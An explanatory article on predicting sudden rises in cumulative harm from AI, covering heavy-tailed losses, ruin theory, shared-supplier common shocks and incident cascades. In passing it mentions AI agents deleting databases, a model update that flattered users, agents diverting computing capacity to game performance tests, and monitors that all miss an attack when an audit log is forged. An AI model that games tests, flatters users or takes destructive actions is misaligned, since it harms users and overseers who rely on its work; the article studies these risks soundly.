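# Predicting sudden increases in cumulative harm from AI: heavy-tailed losses, uncertain estimates and early warning

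## Cumulative AI harm, thresholds and heavy-tailed losses

Cumulative harm from AI is the total damage that AI systems cause across many separate incidents, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy, a coding agent deleting a company's database, or a fault in a popular model disrupting thousands of businesses on the same day. The total matters because an insurer has a fixed amount of capital, and a government can pay for only so much recovery in a year. If harm from AI has grown fairly steadily so far, could the total suddenly jump past such a limit, and would anyone predict it?

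Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, compared four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits. Reported cases grew by between 29.7% and 62.2% a year, depending on the database, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. Eling warns that these figures also reflect reporting habits, wider adoption and changes in what the databases cover, and he cautions against reading them as estimates of loss. Even a perfect count of incidents would leave out the size of the losses, which is the main difficulty in predicting cumulative harm.

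### From single incidents to a running total

An AI incident is an event or series of events in which an AI system leads to harm. In *Name it to tame it*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists four kinds of harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment.

A loss, written Z, is the size of the harm from one incident. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, defines incremental loss as the loss with the system minus the loss under a stated baseline. Incremental loss can be negative if, for example, a diagnostic tool makes mistakes but fewer than doctors made without it.

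Cumulative loss, X(t), is the sum of all losses up to time t. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, apply a standard insurance formula to AI:

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

N(t) is the number of losses up to time t, and each Z is the size of one loss. In the basic version, losses arrive at random at a constant average rate λ (a Poisson process), and their sizes are drawn independently from the same distribution.

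The rate λ depends on how much people use AI, so it can rise even while AI becomes much safer per use. Exposure is the amount of use over which one counts incidents, such as miles driven or queries answered. Road safety statistics divide deaths by vehicle miles, and Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, tried to calculate a similar rate for the most capable AI models. From 2023 to 2025, their index of incidents grew by roughly 100% a year and their index of usage by roughly 350% a year. At those rates, incidents quadrupled in two years while usage rose about twentyfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. They consider the data too noisy, and the period too short, for strong conclusions.

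### Thresholds, and what they measure

A threshold, L, is a level of cumulative loss that matters if it is crossed. An insurance policy's limit is one example, because it usually applies to the total of all claims in a policy year. The reinsurer Munich Re sells cover for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Other thresholds are not numerical, such as the OECD's "AI disaster", which techUK, a British technology trade association, summarises as an incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources.

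Some legal limits apply only to single incidents, though they look like thresholds for total harm. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that the law refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents up. They give the example of the chatbot Grok, which at its peak generated about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour. Each image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-level severity scale, but the millions of images together reach 4 or 5. The same record can therefore stay within a limit on Z and exceed a limit on X(t).

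The larger problem is that money, deaths and the erosion of institutions have no common scale. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which supplied the data for *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), has separate severity ratings for ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and damage to democracy. Gomez and colleagues had the same problem when they tested their criteria on real cases. Deepfakes and the psychological harm some people suffer from talking to chatbots each scored 3 in several categories but did not reach 4 in any, and the criteria had no rule for adding scores across categories.

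Different kinds of harm can be put on a single scale by pricing each one, but the prices then affect whether the total crosses a threshold. Suppose a year brings 40 deaths and $700 million of damage, and the threshold is $1 billion. At $5 million per death the total is $900 million, below the threshold. At $10 million per death it is $1.1 billion, above it. Every threshold therefore depends on how harm is measured. It also depends on the period over which harm is added up, since yearly insurance limits reset and societies recover. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that small AI harms could weaken a society until a modest shock makes it collapse. The paper lists risk assessment, historical precedent, expert consensus and regular updating as requirements for setting a critical threshold, but it does not give a value.

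### Heavy tails

Here are two invented records of ten losses each, with the same total and the same average.

| | Losses in order of arrival ($ million) | Total | Largest loss as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-tailed | 9, 12, 7, 10, 14, 8, 11, 6, 13, 10 | 100 | 14% |
| Heavy-tailed | 2, 1, 4, 1, 10, 3, 1, 6, 70, 2 | 100 | 70% |

Suppose the threshold is $50 million. In the light-tailed record, the total is $38 million after four losses, so an observer would expect it to cross the threshold within the next loss or two, and it does so with the fifth. In the heavy-tailed record, the total is $28 million after eight losses, an average of $3.5 million per loss. An analyst extrapolating from that average would expect the crossing to take about seven more losses, but the ninth loss raises the total to $98 million.

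A distribution has a heavy tail when very large losses are far more common than under an exponential or normal distribution. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) defines a random variable Z, such as the size of a loss, as heavy-tailed if the expected value of $e^{sZ}$ is infinite for every positive s, which means that its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. The principle of the single big jump, usually applied to heavy-tailed distributions, is that an unusually large total most likely comes from one huge loss.

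The standard example is the Pareto distribution. With a smallest possible loss θ, the probability that a loss exceeds x is

$$P(Z > x) = \left(\frac{\theta}{x}\right)^{\alpha}, \quad x \ge \theta$$

The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Losses above ten times a given size are a hundred times rarer than losses above that size when α = 2, but only ten times rarer when α = 1. The chance that a loss exceeds twenty times the mean is about 1 in 485 million under an exponential distribution, which has a light tail, and 1 in 1,600 under a Pareto distribution with α = 2.

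Many loss distributions have an approximately Pareto tail, meaning that for large x the probability of a loss exceeding x is roughly proportional to x^−α, though not all heavy tails take this form. *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples* (2018) proves that, in large samples, the largest loss's share of the total decreases steadily as α rises.

The tail index also determines whether the mean and variance are finite. Possible losses can be divided into tenfold bands, such as $1 million to $10 million and $10 million to $100 million. Each band's contribution to the mean depends on how often its losses happen and how large they are. At α = 2, each band contributes a tenth as much as the one below it, so the mean is finite. At α = 1, losses in each band are ten times larger than in the band below but ten times rarer, so every band contributes the same amount. Below 1, higher bands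 contribute more than lower ones. Because there are infinitely many bands, the mean is infinite when α is 1 or less. The same reasoning applied to squared losses shows that the variance is infinite when α is 2 or less.

When the tail exponent α is between 1 and 2, the average of the observed losses converges slowly to the true mean, and the usual margin of error is invalid because it relies on the variance, which is infinite. At α = 1.5, halving the typical error takes about eight times as much data, instead of the usual four. When α is 1 or below, the mean is infinite. Any real dataset still has a finite average that looks ordinary, but it tends to rise as more losses are recorded, mostly in jumps.

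Even when the variance is finite, an average of heavy-tailed losses can need many observations to become stable. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, calculated that at α = 3 an average of Pareto losses needs 543 observations to be as stable as an average of 30 normally distributed ones. At an α of about 1.14, which corresponds to the popular "80/20" rule, it needs more than a billion extra observations.

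Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, defend these models because they often fit loss data better, while accepting that no real loss is infinite, since there is only so much money in the world. They note that if losses are capped, the results may vary with the cap or even mislead. The estimates of α that they collect include 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses. Carpenter and colleagues assume a finite mean loss when they develop their formula for AI catastrophes, an assumption that fails if AI losses resemble cyber losses. They do warn against treating the worst harm so far as the worst that can happen, a related mistake that Taleb named the Lucretius problem. Trout and colleagues see the worst cases already growing, from a refund that Air Canada's chatbot made up in 2022 to a 2025 lawsuit alleging that Google's AI search feature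 cost a solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

### Three routes to a crossing

Cumulative harm can reach a threshold through steady accumulation, in which many moderate losses add up and none dominates. X(t) then grows at about λ times the mean loss. Twenty losses a year with a mean of $5 million add about $100 million a year, so the total reaches $1 billion in about ten years. Harm accumulates faster as AI use rises, but forecasters can measure that rise and account for it.

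A single very large loss can also push the total past the threshold from far below, as in the heavy-tailed record above. This can happen without any change in the underlying process, because a loss that large was always possible and the earlier record was too short to contain one.

Regime change is a lasting change in the process that produces losses, affecting their rate, their sizes or their dependence on one another. Trout and colleagues describe several ways this could happen with AI. Three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one flaw could cause losses at many firms whose losses used to look unrelated. A new model could also cause a regime change without any flaw, because it can do things that earlier models could not. Their example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, which can find and exploit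 previously unknown software vulnerabilities on its own.

A short record is often not enough to distinguish these explanations. After the $70 million loss in the table, nobody could tell from the ten numbers alone whether the process had changed or had produced one of its rare large values. The routes can also combine, as when steady accumulation brings the total close enough to L for a moderate loss to push it past L.

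In insurance, accumulation risk is the risk that one event produces claims on many policies at once, as defined in the glossary of Trout and colleagues. It does not refer to a total that builds up over time. Suppose a thousand firms each lose $100,000. If the losses come from unrelated mistakes over ten years, X(t) rises gradually by $100 million and the insurer can adjust its prices along the way. If they all come from one faulty model update on one afternoon, which is accumulation in the insurers' sense, the insurer owes the $100 million at once.

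### Probability, date and alarm

Predicting a sudden increase in harm from AI can mean three things, which earthquake science names separately: long-term probabilities, predictions and early warning. The US Geological Survey (USGS) explains these terms in *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities*. It puts the probability of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake in the Los Angeles area within 30 years at 60%. A prediction would have to state the date and time, the place and the magnitude, and the USGS says no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake. Early warning reaches people after the earthquake has started, seconds to tens of seconds before the shaking arrives.

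For cumulative AI harm, the first kind of forecast is the probability that X(t) crosses L within a stated period. A forecaster can compute this probability without knowing when the crossing will happen, but if losses are heavy-tailed, it is very sensitive to α. Suppose ten losses of at least $1 million occur each year and their sizes follow a Pareto distribution. The chance that at least one loss in the next ten years exceeds $10 billion is about 0.01% if α is 1.5, 1% if α is 1, and 15% if α is 0.7.

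Predicting the date of a crossing is a much stronger claim, but steady accumulation can support it. In the example of twenty losses a year, if the sizes follow an exponential distribution, the total reaches $1 billion after ten years, give or take about one year. The date can't be predicted this way when one very large loss causes the crossing. If losses arrive at random at a constant rate, ten years without such a loss don't change the chance of one in the next ten.

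An alarm shortly before harm crosses the threshold requires a measurable change that comes early enough to act on and is usually followed by a crossing, but it doesn't require predicting the date years ahead. The second condition is hard to meet. For example, according to the USGS, about 5% of earthquakes are followed by a larger one nearby within a week, so an alarm after every earthquake would be false about 95% of the time. For continuing AI harms, Gomez and colleagues propose raising the alarm when the rate, severity or distribution of harm changes abnormally, as banks already do with fraud losses. This might give warning when the process causing the harm changes and the first losses are smaller, but it cannot give warning of a single huge loss from an unchanged process, because there is no earlier change to detect.

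## Probability theory: how a total of heavy-tailed losses crosses a threshold

Mathematicians who study insurance have shown that when a total of heavy-tailed random losses crosses a high threshold, the cause is usually a single very large loss, and the losses before it look ordinary. With light-tailed losses, many have to be somewhat larger than normal, so the total rises visibly towards the threshold before crossing it.

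The standard results assume that losses are independent and that their rate and size distribution never change. Dependence can make crossing the threshold more likely. Klinge and Schmeck (2026) show in *Asymptotics of Ruin Probabilities in a Subordinated Cramér-Lundberg Model* that an insurer is more likely to fail when its claims arrive in clusters, even if the expected total stays the same.

### The single big jump principle

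The principle holds for a class of distributions that mathematicians call subexponential. In their survey of the class, Goldie and Klüppelberg, in *Subexponential Distributions*, define it by comparing the sum of several independent positive losses with the largest of them. A distribution is subexponential if

$$\frac{P(Z_1 + \dots + Z_n > x)}{P(\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_n) > x)} \to 1 \quad \text{as } x \to \infty$$

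For very large x, then, the total exceeds x about as often as the largest single loss does. If one loss exceeds x with probability p, at least one of n losses does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is close to np when np is small. This gives the usual form of the principle:

$$P(Z_1 + \dots + Z_n > x) \approx n \, P(Z > x) \quad \text{for large } x$$

Pareto and lognormal distributions are both subexponential. So are Weibull distributions with a shape parameter below 1, whose tails shrink faster than any power law but more slowly than an exponential. All subexponential distributions are heavy-tailed, but a few heavy-tailed distributions are not subexponential. Vezzani, Barkai and Burioni (2019), in *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling*, point out that these Weibull distributions have a finite mean and variance, so big jumps can occur even when both are finite. An analyst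 who can't tell whether AI losses are Pareto or lognormal can therefore expect an extreme total to come from one loss in either case, although the two distributions may give very different probabilities of reaching that total.

Two heavy-tailed losses are more likely to exceed a high combined threshold because one is very large than because both are moderately large. Suppose two independent losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1 million and α = 1.5. The chance that a given loss exceeds $1,000 million on its own is 1,000^(−1.5), or about 1 in 32,000. The chance that both losses exceed $500 million is 500^(−1.5) squared, or about 1 in 125 million, which makes it about 4,000 times less likely.

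Exponential losses behave differently from heavy-tailed ones. If the losses are independent with mean m, the chance that one exceeds x is e^(−x/m), and the chance that two both exceed x/2 is (e^(−x/(2m)))², which is also e^(−x/m). Splitting the amount between two losses doesn't make it less likely, and there are many ways to split it, so a large total comes from both losses more often than from one alone. With a hundred losses, the excess spreads over all of them.

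### An example with 100 losses

Suppose 100 losses occur in a year, and their sizes follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1 million and α = 1.5. The expected loss is $3 million each, so the expected total is $300 million. How likely is the total to exceed $1 billion?

The basic formula needs an adjustment, because the other losses will contribute about $300 million anyway. One loss has to supply only the remaining $700 million. Goldie and Klüppelberg give this version of the formula, in which x is the excess over the expected total:

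$$P(\text{total} > 1000) \approx 100 \times 700^{-1.5} \approx 0.54\%$$

Nearly all of this probability comes from years with one enormous loss. The table compares this distribution with two others that have the same mean.

| Distribution of losses (mean $3 million) | Chance that 100 losses exceed $1 billion | Typical largest loss when they do |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 0.54%, or 1 in 185 | $1,100 million |
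| Pareto, α = 3 | 0.00023%, or 1 in 430,000 | $880 million |
| Exponential | about 1.5 × 10^(−51) | $50 million |

With exponential losses, the total would practically never reach $1 billion. If it did, the increase would be spread across all 100 losses. They would average about $10 million instead of $3 million, and the largest would make up about 5% of the total, as in a normal year.

Armendáriz and Loulakis (2009) prove in *Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations* that when the total of heavy-tailed losses of the subexponential class is extremely large, all the losses except the largest behave like an ordinary sample. In the example with α = 1.5, the other 99 would still average about $3 million. The second-largest loss would typically be about $27 million, roughly the size of the largest loss in a normal year. The huge loss is equally likely to come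 at any position in the sequence, so an analyst who had seen only the other 99 would see no sign of it.

The total also tends to jump well past the threshold. Pareto losses that exceed $700 million average α/(α − 1) times that amount, which is $2.1 billion when α = 1.5. The year's total then averages about $2.4 billion, or $1.4 billion above the threshold. A few very large losses raise this average, and the median excess is about $400 million. An emergency fund covering only the first $100 million above the threshold would usually run out.

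### What the record looks like before a crossing

Ruin theory, a branch of insurance mathematics that dates to 1903, studies how insurers run out of money. In the classical model, an insurer starts with some capital, collects premiums at a constant rate and pays claims that arrive at random. Ruin occurs when cumulative claims exceed the initial capital plus the premiums collected so far. Premiums are higher than the average cost of claims, so the insurer normally grows richer and may never be ruined.

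If claims are light-tailed, ruin follows a long deterioration. Goldie and Klüppelberg describe the path to ruin as looking as if the distribution of claims had changed. Suppose claims are exponentially distributed and premiums are 25% above the average cost of claims. In the rare cases where an insurer with ample capital is ruined, claims arrive about 25% more often than normal and are about 25% larger, until the capital is gone. An observer would have plenty of warning, but could easily mistake this run of bad luck for a change in the underlying process.

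*Large deviations results for subexponential tails, with applications to insurance risk* (Asmussen and Klüppelberg, 1996) proved that when claims are heavy-tailed, an insurer's losses cross the ruin threshold in one big jump. Until then, its capital grows at about the average rate. *On subexponential tails for the maxima* (Korshunov, 2016) proved a similar result for ruin within a limited period. On the most likely path to ruin, a single claim wipes out the initial capital and all the profit made since, so the insurer may have more capital than ever on the day before.

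Even if we knew that ruin would occur, it would be hard to predict when. Asmussen and Klüppelberg found that, for Pareto-like claims and large initial capital, the time of ruin, if it occurs, approximately follows a Pareto distribution. With α = 1.5, half of all eventual ruins happen before cumulative expected profits reach three times the initial capital, and a tenth happen after they pass 99 times the initial capital.

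Extra capital also gives much less protection against heavy-tailed claims. In the exponential example, with an average claim of $3 million, each additional $10 million or so halves the chance of ruin. With Pareto claims and α = 1.5, the insurer has to quadruple its capital to halve that chance.

A society that repairs damage as it occurs is more like a queue than an insurer, because it can't store unused repair capacity the way an insurer stores profits. Goldie and Klüppelberg analyse a queue in which jobs of random size arrive and a server works through them at a constant rate. If job sizes are heavy-tailed, the backlog first passes a high threshold because one huge job arrives while the queue is at an ordinary level. As the backlog slowly drains back past the threshold, smaller jobs can push it over again. When jobs take up 80% of the server's capacity on average, about 80% of crossings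 are these repeat crossings. An operator who monitors the backlog can anticipate them because they start from just below the threshold, but can't anticipate the first crossing this way.

### The crossing hazard

Although the date of a jump is unpredictable, its probability at any moment depends on quantities that a forecaster can estimate. In a short interval dt, a loss arrives with probability λdt. It takes the total past L only if it is larger than the remaining gap, L − X(t). Multiplying the arrival rate by the chance that a loss is large enough gives the crossing hazard, which is the probability of crossing per unit of time:

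$$h(t) = \lambda \, P(Z > L - X(t))$$

The same reasoning works in much more general models. *Ruin Probabilities and Overshoots for General Lévy Insurance Risk Processes* (Klüppelberg, Kyprianou and Maller, 2004) calculates the chance of ruin by adding up the rate of jumps large enough to cause ruin over all the levels that the process passes through on its way up. Vezzani and colleagues multiply the rate of jumps by the chance that a jump is large enough, and show that this works for several physical systems, including some with correlated steps.

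For Pareto losses with minimum θ, the hazard is

$$h(t) = \lambda \left(\frac{\theta}{L - X(t)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

as long as the gap is at least θ. Halving the gap multiplies the hazard by 2^α, which is about 2.8 when α = 1.5. With 100 losses a year and a minimum loss of $1 million, the hazard is 0.32% a year at a gap of $1,000 million, 0.89% at $500 million and 2.5% at $250 million. Exponential losses with the same mean give a hazard of about 10^(−16) a year even when the gap is down to $125 million. It reaches 0.45% a year only when the gap has shrunk to $30 million. Heavy-tailed losses therefore create some danger far below the threshold, and the danger rises gradually as the gap closes.

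A forecaster can update the hazard after every loss. The hazard is proportional to λ, so it doubles if AI use doubles and incidents per use stay the same. Calculating it requires α, which is hard to estimate from few losses.

Even when the hazard is known exactly, the date of the crossing is very uncertain. If the hazard stays at 0.5% a year, the average wait is 200 years, but there is a 5% chance that the crossing comes within about 10 years and a 5% chance that it takes more than about 600.

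Anyone keeping a running total can foresee some crossings after the big jump has happened. In the example of 100 losses in a year, the hazard adds up to about 0.41% over a year in which the total otherwise grows steadily from zero to $300 million. The chance of ending the year above $1 billion is higher, at 0.54%, because in some years a huge loss leaves the total just short of the threshold and ordinary losses then carry it across. For instance, a loss of $800 million in February would leave the total below $1 billion, but by December the total would probably be about $1.1 billion. About a quarter of the crossings in this example happen this way.

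### Thresholds close to the expected total

The single big jump principle applies only to unusually large totals. *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables* (Berger, Birkner and Yuan, 2023) shows how large the total has to be. For Pareto losses with α below 2, one jump dominates when the total exceeds its expected value by much more than n^(1/α) times the minimum loss. (When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, so the excess has to be measured from a different reference point.) In the example of 100 losses with α = 1.5, n^(1/α) times the minimum loss is about $22 million, so an excess of $700 million is well within the range where one jump dominates. If the threshold were $310 million, ordinary variation among many losses could easily take the total past it, and an observer could see the total approaching the threshold.

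When α is above 2, the variance is finite, and the chance that the total exceeds its mean by a large amount x is approximately the sum of two terms. The first is the normal distribution's estimate for many losses combining, and the second is n·P(Z > x), for a single jump. For 100 Pareto losses with α = 3 and a mean of $3 million each, the two terms are about equal at an excess of $37 million, but at $70 million the single-jump term is almost 90 times larger. So even with this much lighter tail, if losses total $370 million when $300 million was expected, the excess probably comes from one large loss.

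The risk of a sudden crossing also depends on the period over which losses add up. Suppose the total in the example with α = 1.5 never resets and losses continue at 100 a year. The expected total then reaches $1 billion after three years and four months. Adding up the hazard over time gives only about a 5% chance that a single loss takes the total past the threshold from more than $100 million below it. In the other 95% of cases, the total first comes within $100 million of the threshold, so observers can see that a crossing is near. Sudden crossings are therefore mainly a danger when the limit resets every year or the system recovers between losses, because the total then normally stays far below the threshold.

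This reassurance fails if α is 1 or less, because there is then no finite expected total for the record to follow. At α = 0.7, the top of the range that Chen and Wang collected for cyber losses, at least one of 100 losses has a 55% chance of exceeding $1 billion, even though the smallest possible loss is still $1 million. The total would be more likely than not to cross the threshold in any given year, and would usually still do so in one jump.

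### Capping single losses

If no single loss can exceed some cap, one jump can't cross a gap larger than the cap. Rhee, Blanchet and Zwart proved in *Sample Path Large Deviations for Lévy Processes and Random Walks* (2016) that when one jump can't produce an extreme event, the event usually happens through the smallest number of big jumps that can. That number is the gap divided by the cap, rounded up. Insurers create such caps by passing the largest part of their risk to reinsurers, as *Efficient Rare-Event Simulation for Multiple Jump Events in Regularly Varying Random Walks* (2017) describes.

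Each additional jump that a crossing requires makes it much rarer. Suppose the number of losses, the gap and the cap all grow a hundredfold. With α = 1.5, the chance of crossing falls about tenfold if one jump is enough, a hundredfold if two are needed and a thousandfold if three are.

If each of the 100 Pareto losses with α = 1.5 is capped at $400 million, it takes two very large losses to push the year's total above $1 billion. The probability of crossing is roughly 0.02%, compared with 0.54% without the cap. The crossing hazard is zero until the total reaches $600 million, because no single loss can cover a larger gap. The first very large loss therefore gives warning of a possible crossing. Since each loss is equally likely to fall at any time in the year, the two are four months apart on average.

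However, most of these alarms would be false, because only a little over 1% of years with a loss at the cap go on to total more than $1 billion in losses. A government or insurer that took expensive precautions after every such loss would almost always find them unnecessary, though it might still accept the expense if crossing the threshold would be disastrous.

The cap's effect changes in steps because it depends on how many large losses are needed to produce the excess. In the example, an excess of $700 million takes two large losses whether the cap is $600 million or $400 million, but three if it is $300 million. *Large Deviations and Metastability Analysis for Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems* (Wang and Rhee, 2024) found the same pattern in systems that drift back to a stable state after each shock. One of its examples is neural network training, where developers often limit the size of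 each update (gradient clipping). As the shocks get smaller, the system takes longer to escape from its stable state, and how fast that time grows depends on how many big jumps an escape requires. Lowering the cap enough to require one more jump can therefore greatly lengthen the time to escape.

These results apply only when something limits the loss itself. An insurance policy's limit caps what the insurer pays, but the harm can exceed that limit, leaving the victims or the state to bear the rest. To prevent a single loss from crossing the threshold, a cap must also be smaller than the remaining gap. The world's total wealth, for instance, is far too high a cap to protect a threshold of $1 billion. The months of warning between two large losses also disappear if one faulty model update causes both on the same afternoon.

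## Formal models: when AI failures share a cause or trigger one another

When AI failures share a cause or trigger one another, cumulative harm can jump even if each loss is small and light-tailed. Researchers have modelled three ways this could happen: one fault hits many deployments at once, one incident sets off others, or a system changes abruptly when some condition passes a critical value. The models show what a forecaster would need to know, but the researchers have not fitted any of them to records of AI losses.

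### The common-shock floor

A common shock is one fault that causes losses in many deployments at once because they share a model or supplier. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, analyse what such a shock does to the average loss. Suppose K deployments run on the same AI model, and deployment k loses this amount in a year:

$$Z_k = M B + e_k$$

B equals 1 if the shared fault occurs that year, which has probability φ, and 0 if it doesn't. M is what the fault costs each deployment, and e_k is the cost of the deployment's own, unrelated mistakes, with mean μ. The average over all deployments is

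$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Z_k = M B + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k$$

As K grows, the last term approaches μ because unrelated mistakes average out, but MB stays the same because B has the same value for every deployment.

Suppose a shared fault has a 0.5% chance each year of costing every deployment $1 million, while each deployment's own mistakes cost $10,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $100,000. The standard deviation of the average loss per deployment is about $122,000 with one deployment. It is about $71,000 with either 100 or 10,000 deployments, nearly all of it from the shared fault.

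Nagaraj and Lee measure this floor by expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1% of years. In the example, with very many deployments, half of those years contain the fault and cost each deployment $1.01 million on average, while the other half cost $10,000. The expected shortfall is therefore $510,000 per deployment, although the expected loss over all years is only $15,000. Without the shared fault, it would fall to $10,000. The general formula for the floor is

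$$\frac{M\phi}{1-\tau} + \mu$$

where 1 − τ is the share of years that count as the worst, and φ is no larger than that share.

For cumulative harm, the total matters more than the average, and each added deployment makes the possible jump larger. With 1,000 deployments, an ordinary year costs about $10 million, and a year with a fault shared by all of them costs about $1.01 billion. Loss records from earlier years might look light-tailed and show no sign of this risk. The jump consists of a thousand losses of about $1 million each, although in the yearly total it looks like the single very large loss that causes a jump when losses are heavy-tailed.

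Using several providers makes the largest losses less likely but smaller ones more likely. If three providers each serve a third of the 1,000 deployments and their faults are independent, the total passes $1 billion only if all three have a fault in the same year. The chance of that is about 1 in 8 million, compared with 1 in 200 with a single provider. However, a total above $300 million becomes about three times as likely, because a fault at any one provider is enough.

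The averaging argument fails if the unrelated losses have an infinite mean, as some estimates for cyber losses suggest.

### How many deployments share a supplier

Trout and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google serve more than 80% of AI deployments. If the three companies had equal shares, a fault at one could reach about 27% of all deployments. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also supply roughly 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on, so an outage at one of them could affect customers of several model providers.

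Even a deliberate change to a shared model can cause problems. In 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions.

Trout and colleagues give two reasons why one provider's faults may spread less widely than its market share suggests. Each provider offers several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup model from another company. A backup helps when a model stops working, because the developer notices and can switch. It helps much less when a model gives subtly wrong answers, because the developer has no reason to switch until the losses appear.

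Using different models also doesn't remove every common cause of failure. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents can fail together without sharing a model if they defer to one another more when conditions are bad. Suppose each agent's loss equals an independent loss with mean μ plus a fraction d of the average loss among the others. The average loss across all agents is then μ/(1 − d). If d rises from 0.2 in calm conditions to 0.8 in a crisis, the average loss quadruples for all agents at once.

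### Monitoring and irreversible actions

Nagaraj and Lee also argue that monitoring can't reduce the chance of an irreversible event, such as an agent sending a payment or deleting a production database. They assume that the harmful action takes no time, that it occurs at a rate Λ which depends only on what the agent is able to do, and that nothing an operator does while the agent is running changes this rate. The chance of at least one such event by time T is then

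$$1 - e^{-\Lambda T}$$

however many monitors the operator uses. At a rate of 2% a year, for example, the chance over five years is 9.5%.

This result follows almost directly from the assumptions, which don't always hold. An agent may write down a plan to delete a database before doing so, and an operator who stops it at that point has reduced the rate. A monitor can also intervene if the action takes time because a payment has to settle or a person has to confirm it. Nagaraj and Lee accept the second point but classify such delays as prevention, because someone has to build them into the system beforehand. Their result therefore applies to harmful actions that are instantaneous and come without usable warning.

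When harm develops gradually, monitoring works if it is fast enough. In one example, a trading agent drifts towards its borrowing limit and would reach it in 20 seconds. A monitor that checks every tenth of a second detects the drift after about 3.5 seconds on average. By the same formula, a monitor that checks every 30 seconds needs about 17 minutes.

Monitors can also share a blind spot. If the errors of N monitors each have variance σ² and correlation r, the variance of their average error is

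$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{N}\right)$$

which never falls below rσ². For instance, five monitors that read the same audit log will all miss an attack if the attacker forges the log.

### When AI behaviour makes a common loss more likely

The models so far take the probability of a common shock as fixed. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, makes it depend on what AI agents do. Firms in this model give computing capacity to agents, which divert some of it to goals their owners don't share, such as gaming a performance test. The probability of a common loss that destroys part of every firm's output is

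$$q = 1 - e^{-\xi D}$$

where D is the total diverted capacity and ξ is how strongly diversion raises the risk. (Pinter writes X for diverted capacity, which has nothing to do with cumulative loss, X(t).) If each unit of diverted capacity has the same small, independent chance of causing the common loss, the chance that none of them does so is e^(−ξD), which gives the formula.

The formula rises smoothly, but the agents' response to the risk can produce sudden changes. They value both the firm's profits and their test scores, and a common loss would reduce only the profits. As diversion raises the risk, useful work becomes less attractive to them and they divert even more. But diversion also leaves less capacity for production, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall, which counteracts this by making the remaining useful AI work more profitable.

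With one set of illustrative parameters, these forces balance when about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity is diverted. At those levels, the formula gives a probability of a common loss of 14%, 83% and 99% respectively. The same economy could therefore be fairly safe or almost certain to suffer the loss, depending on what agents expect each other to do.

### Incidents that trigger further incidents

A common shock hits many deployments in parallel, but incidents can also form a chain. For example, an attacker may take over one agent and use it to compromise others through a shared tool. A Hawkes process describes such chains by letting each incident temporarily raise the rate of new ones:

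$$\lambda(t) = \lambda_0 + n \sum_{t_i < t} g(t - t_i)$$

λ₀ is the rate of incidents that start by themselves, and the t_i are the times of past incidents. The function g describes how quickly the effect of an incident fades, and its total area is 1. The branching ratio, n, is the average number of further incidents that one incident directly triggers.

One initial incident triggers n others on average. Each of those triggers n more, which adds n², and so on. If n is below 1, the mean size of the whole cluster, including the initial incident, is

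$$1 + n + n^2 + n^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-n}$$

The long-run rate of incidents is λ₀/(1 − n). The factor 1/(1 − n) is 2 when n = 0.5, 10 when n = 0.9 and 100 when n = 0.99, so an increase in n from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the number of incidents by ten. If agents gradually share more tools and exchange more messages, losses could rise abruptly even though n rises slowly.

Cluster sizes also become very unequal as n approaches 1. If the number of incidents that each one triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the probability that a cluster contains exactly k incidents is

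$$P(S = k) = \frac{e^{-nk}(nk)^{k-1}}{k!}$$

For large k, Stirling's approximation for k! simplifies this to

$$P(S = k) \approx \frac{1}{n\sqrt{2\pi}} \, k^{-3/2} \, e^{-k(n - 1 - \ln n)}$$

When n = 1, the exponential factor equals 1 and only the power law remains. The chance of a cluster larger than k is then proportional to k^(−1/2), a tail index of 0.5, so the mean cluster size is infinite. When n is below 1, the exponential factor cuts the tail off at around 2/(1 − n)² incidents, which is about 200 for n = 0.9 and 20,000 for n = 0.99. Cluster sizes are then not strictly heavy-tailed, but well below the cut-off they behave much like heavy-tailed losses.

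| Branching ratio | Mean cluster size | Chance of more than 100 incidents | Chance of more than 1,000 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 in 70 billion | practically zero |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.7% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7% | 1.7% |

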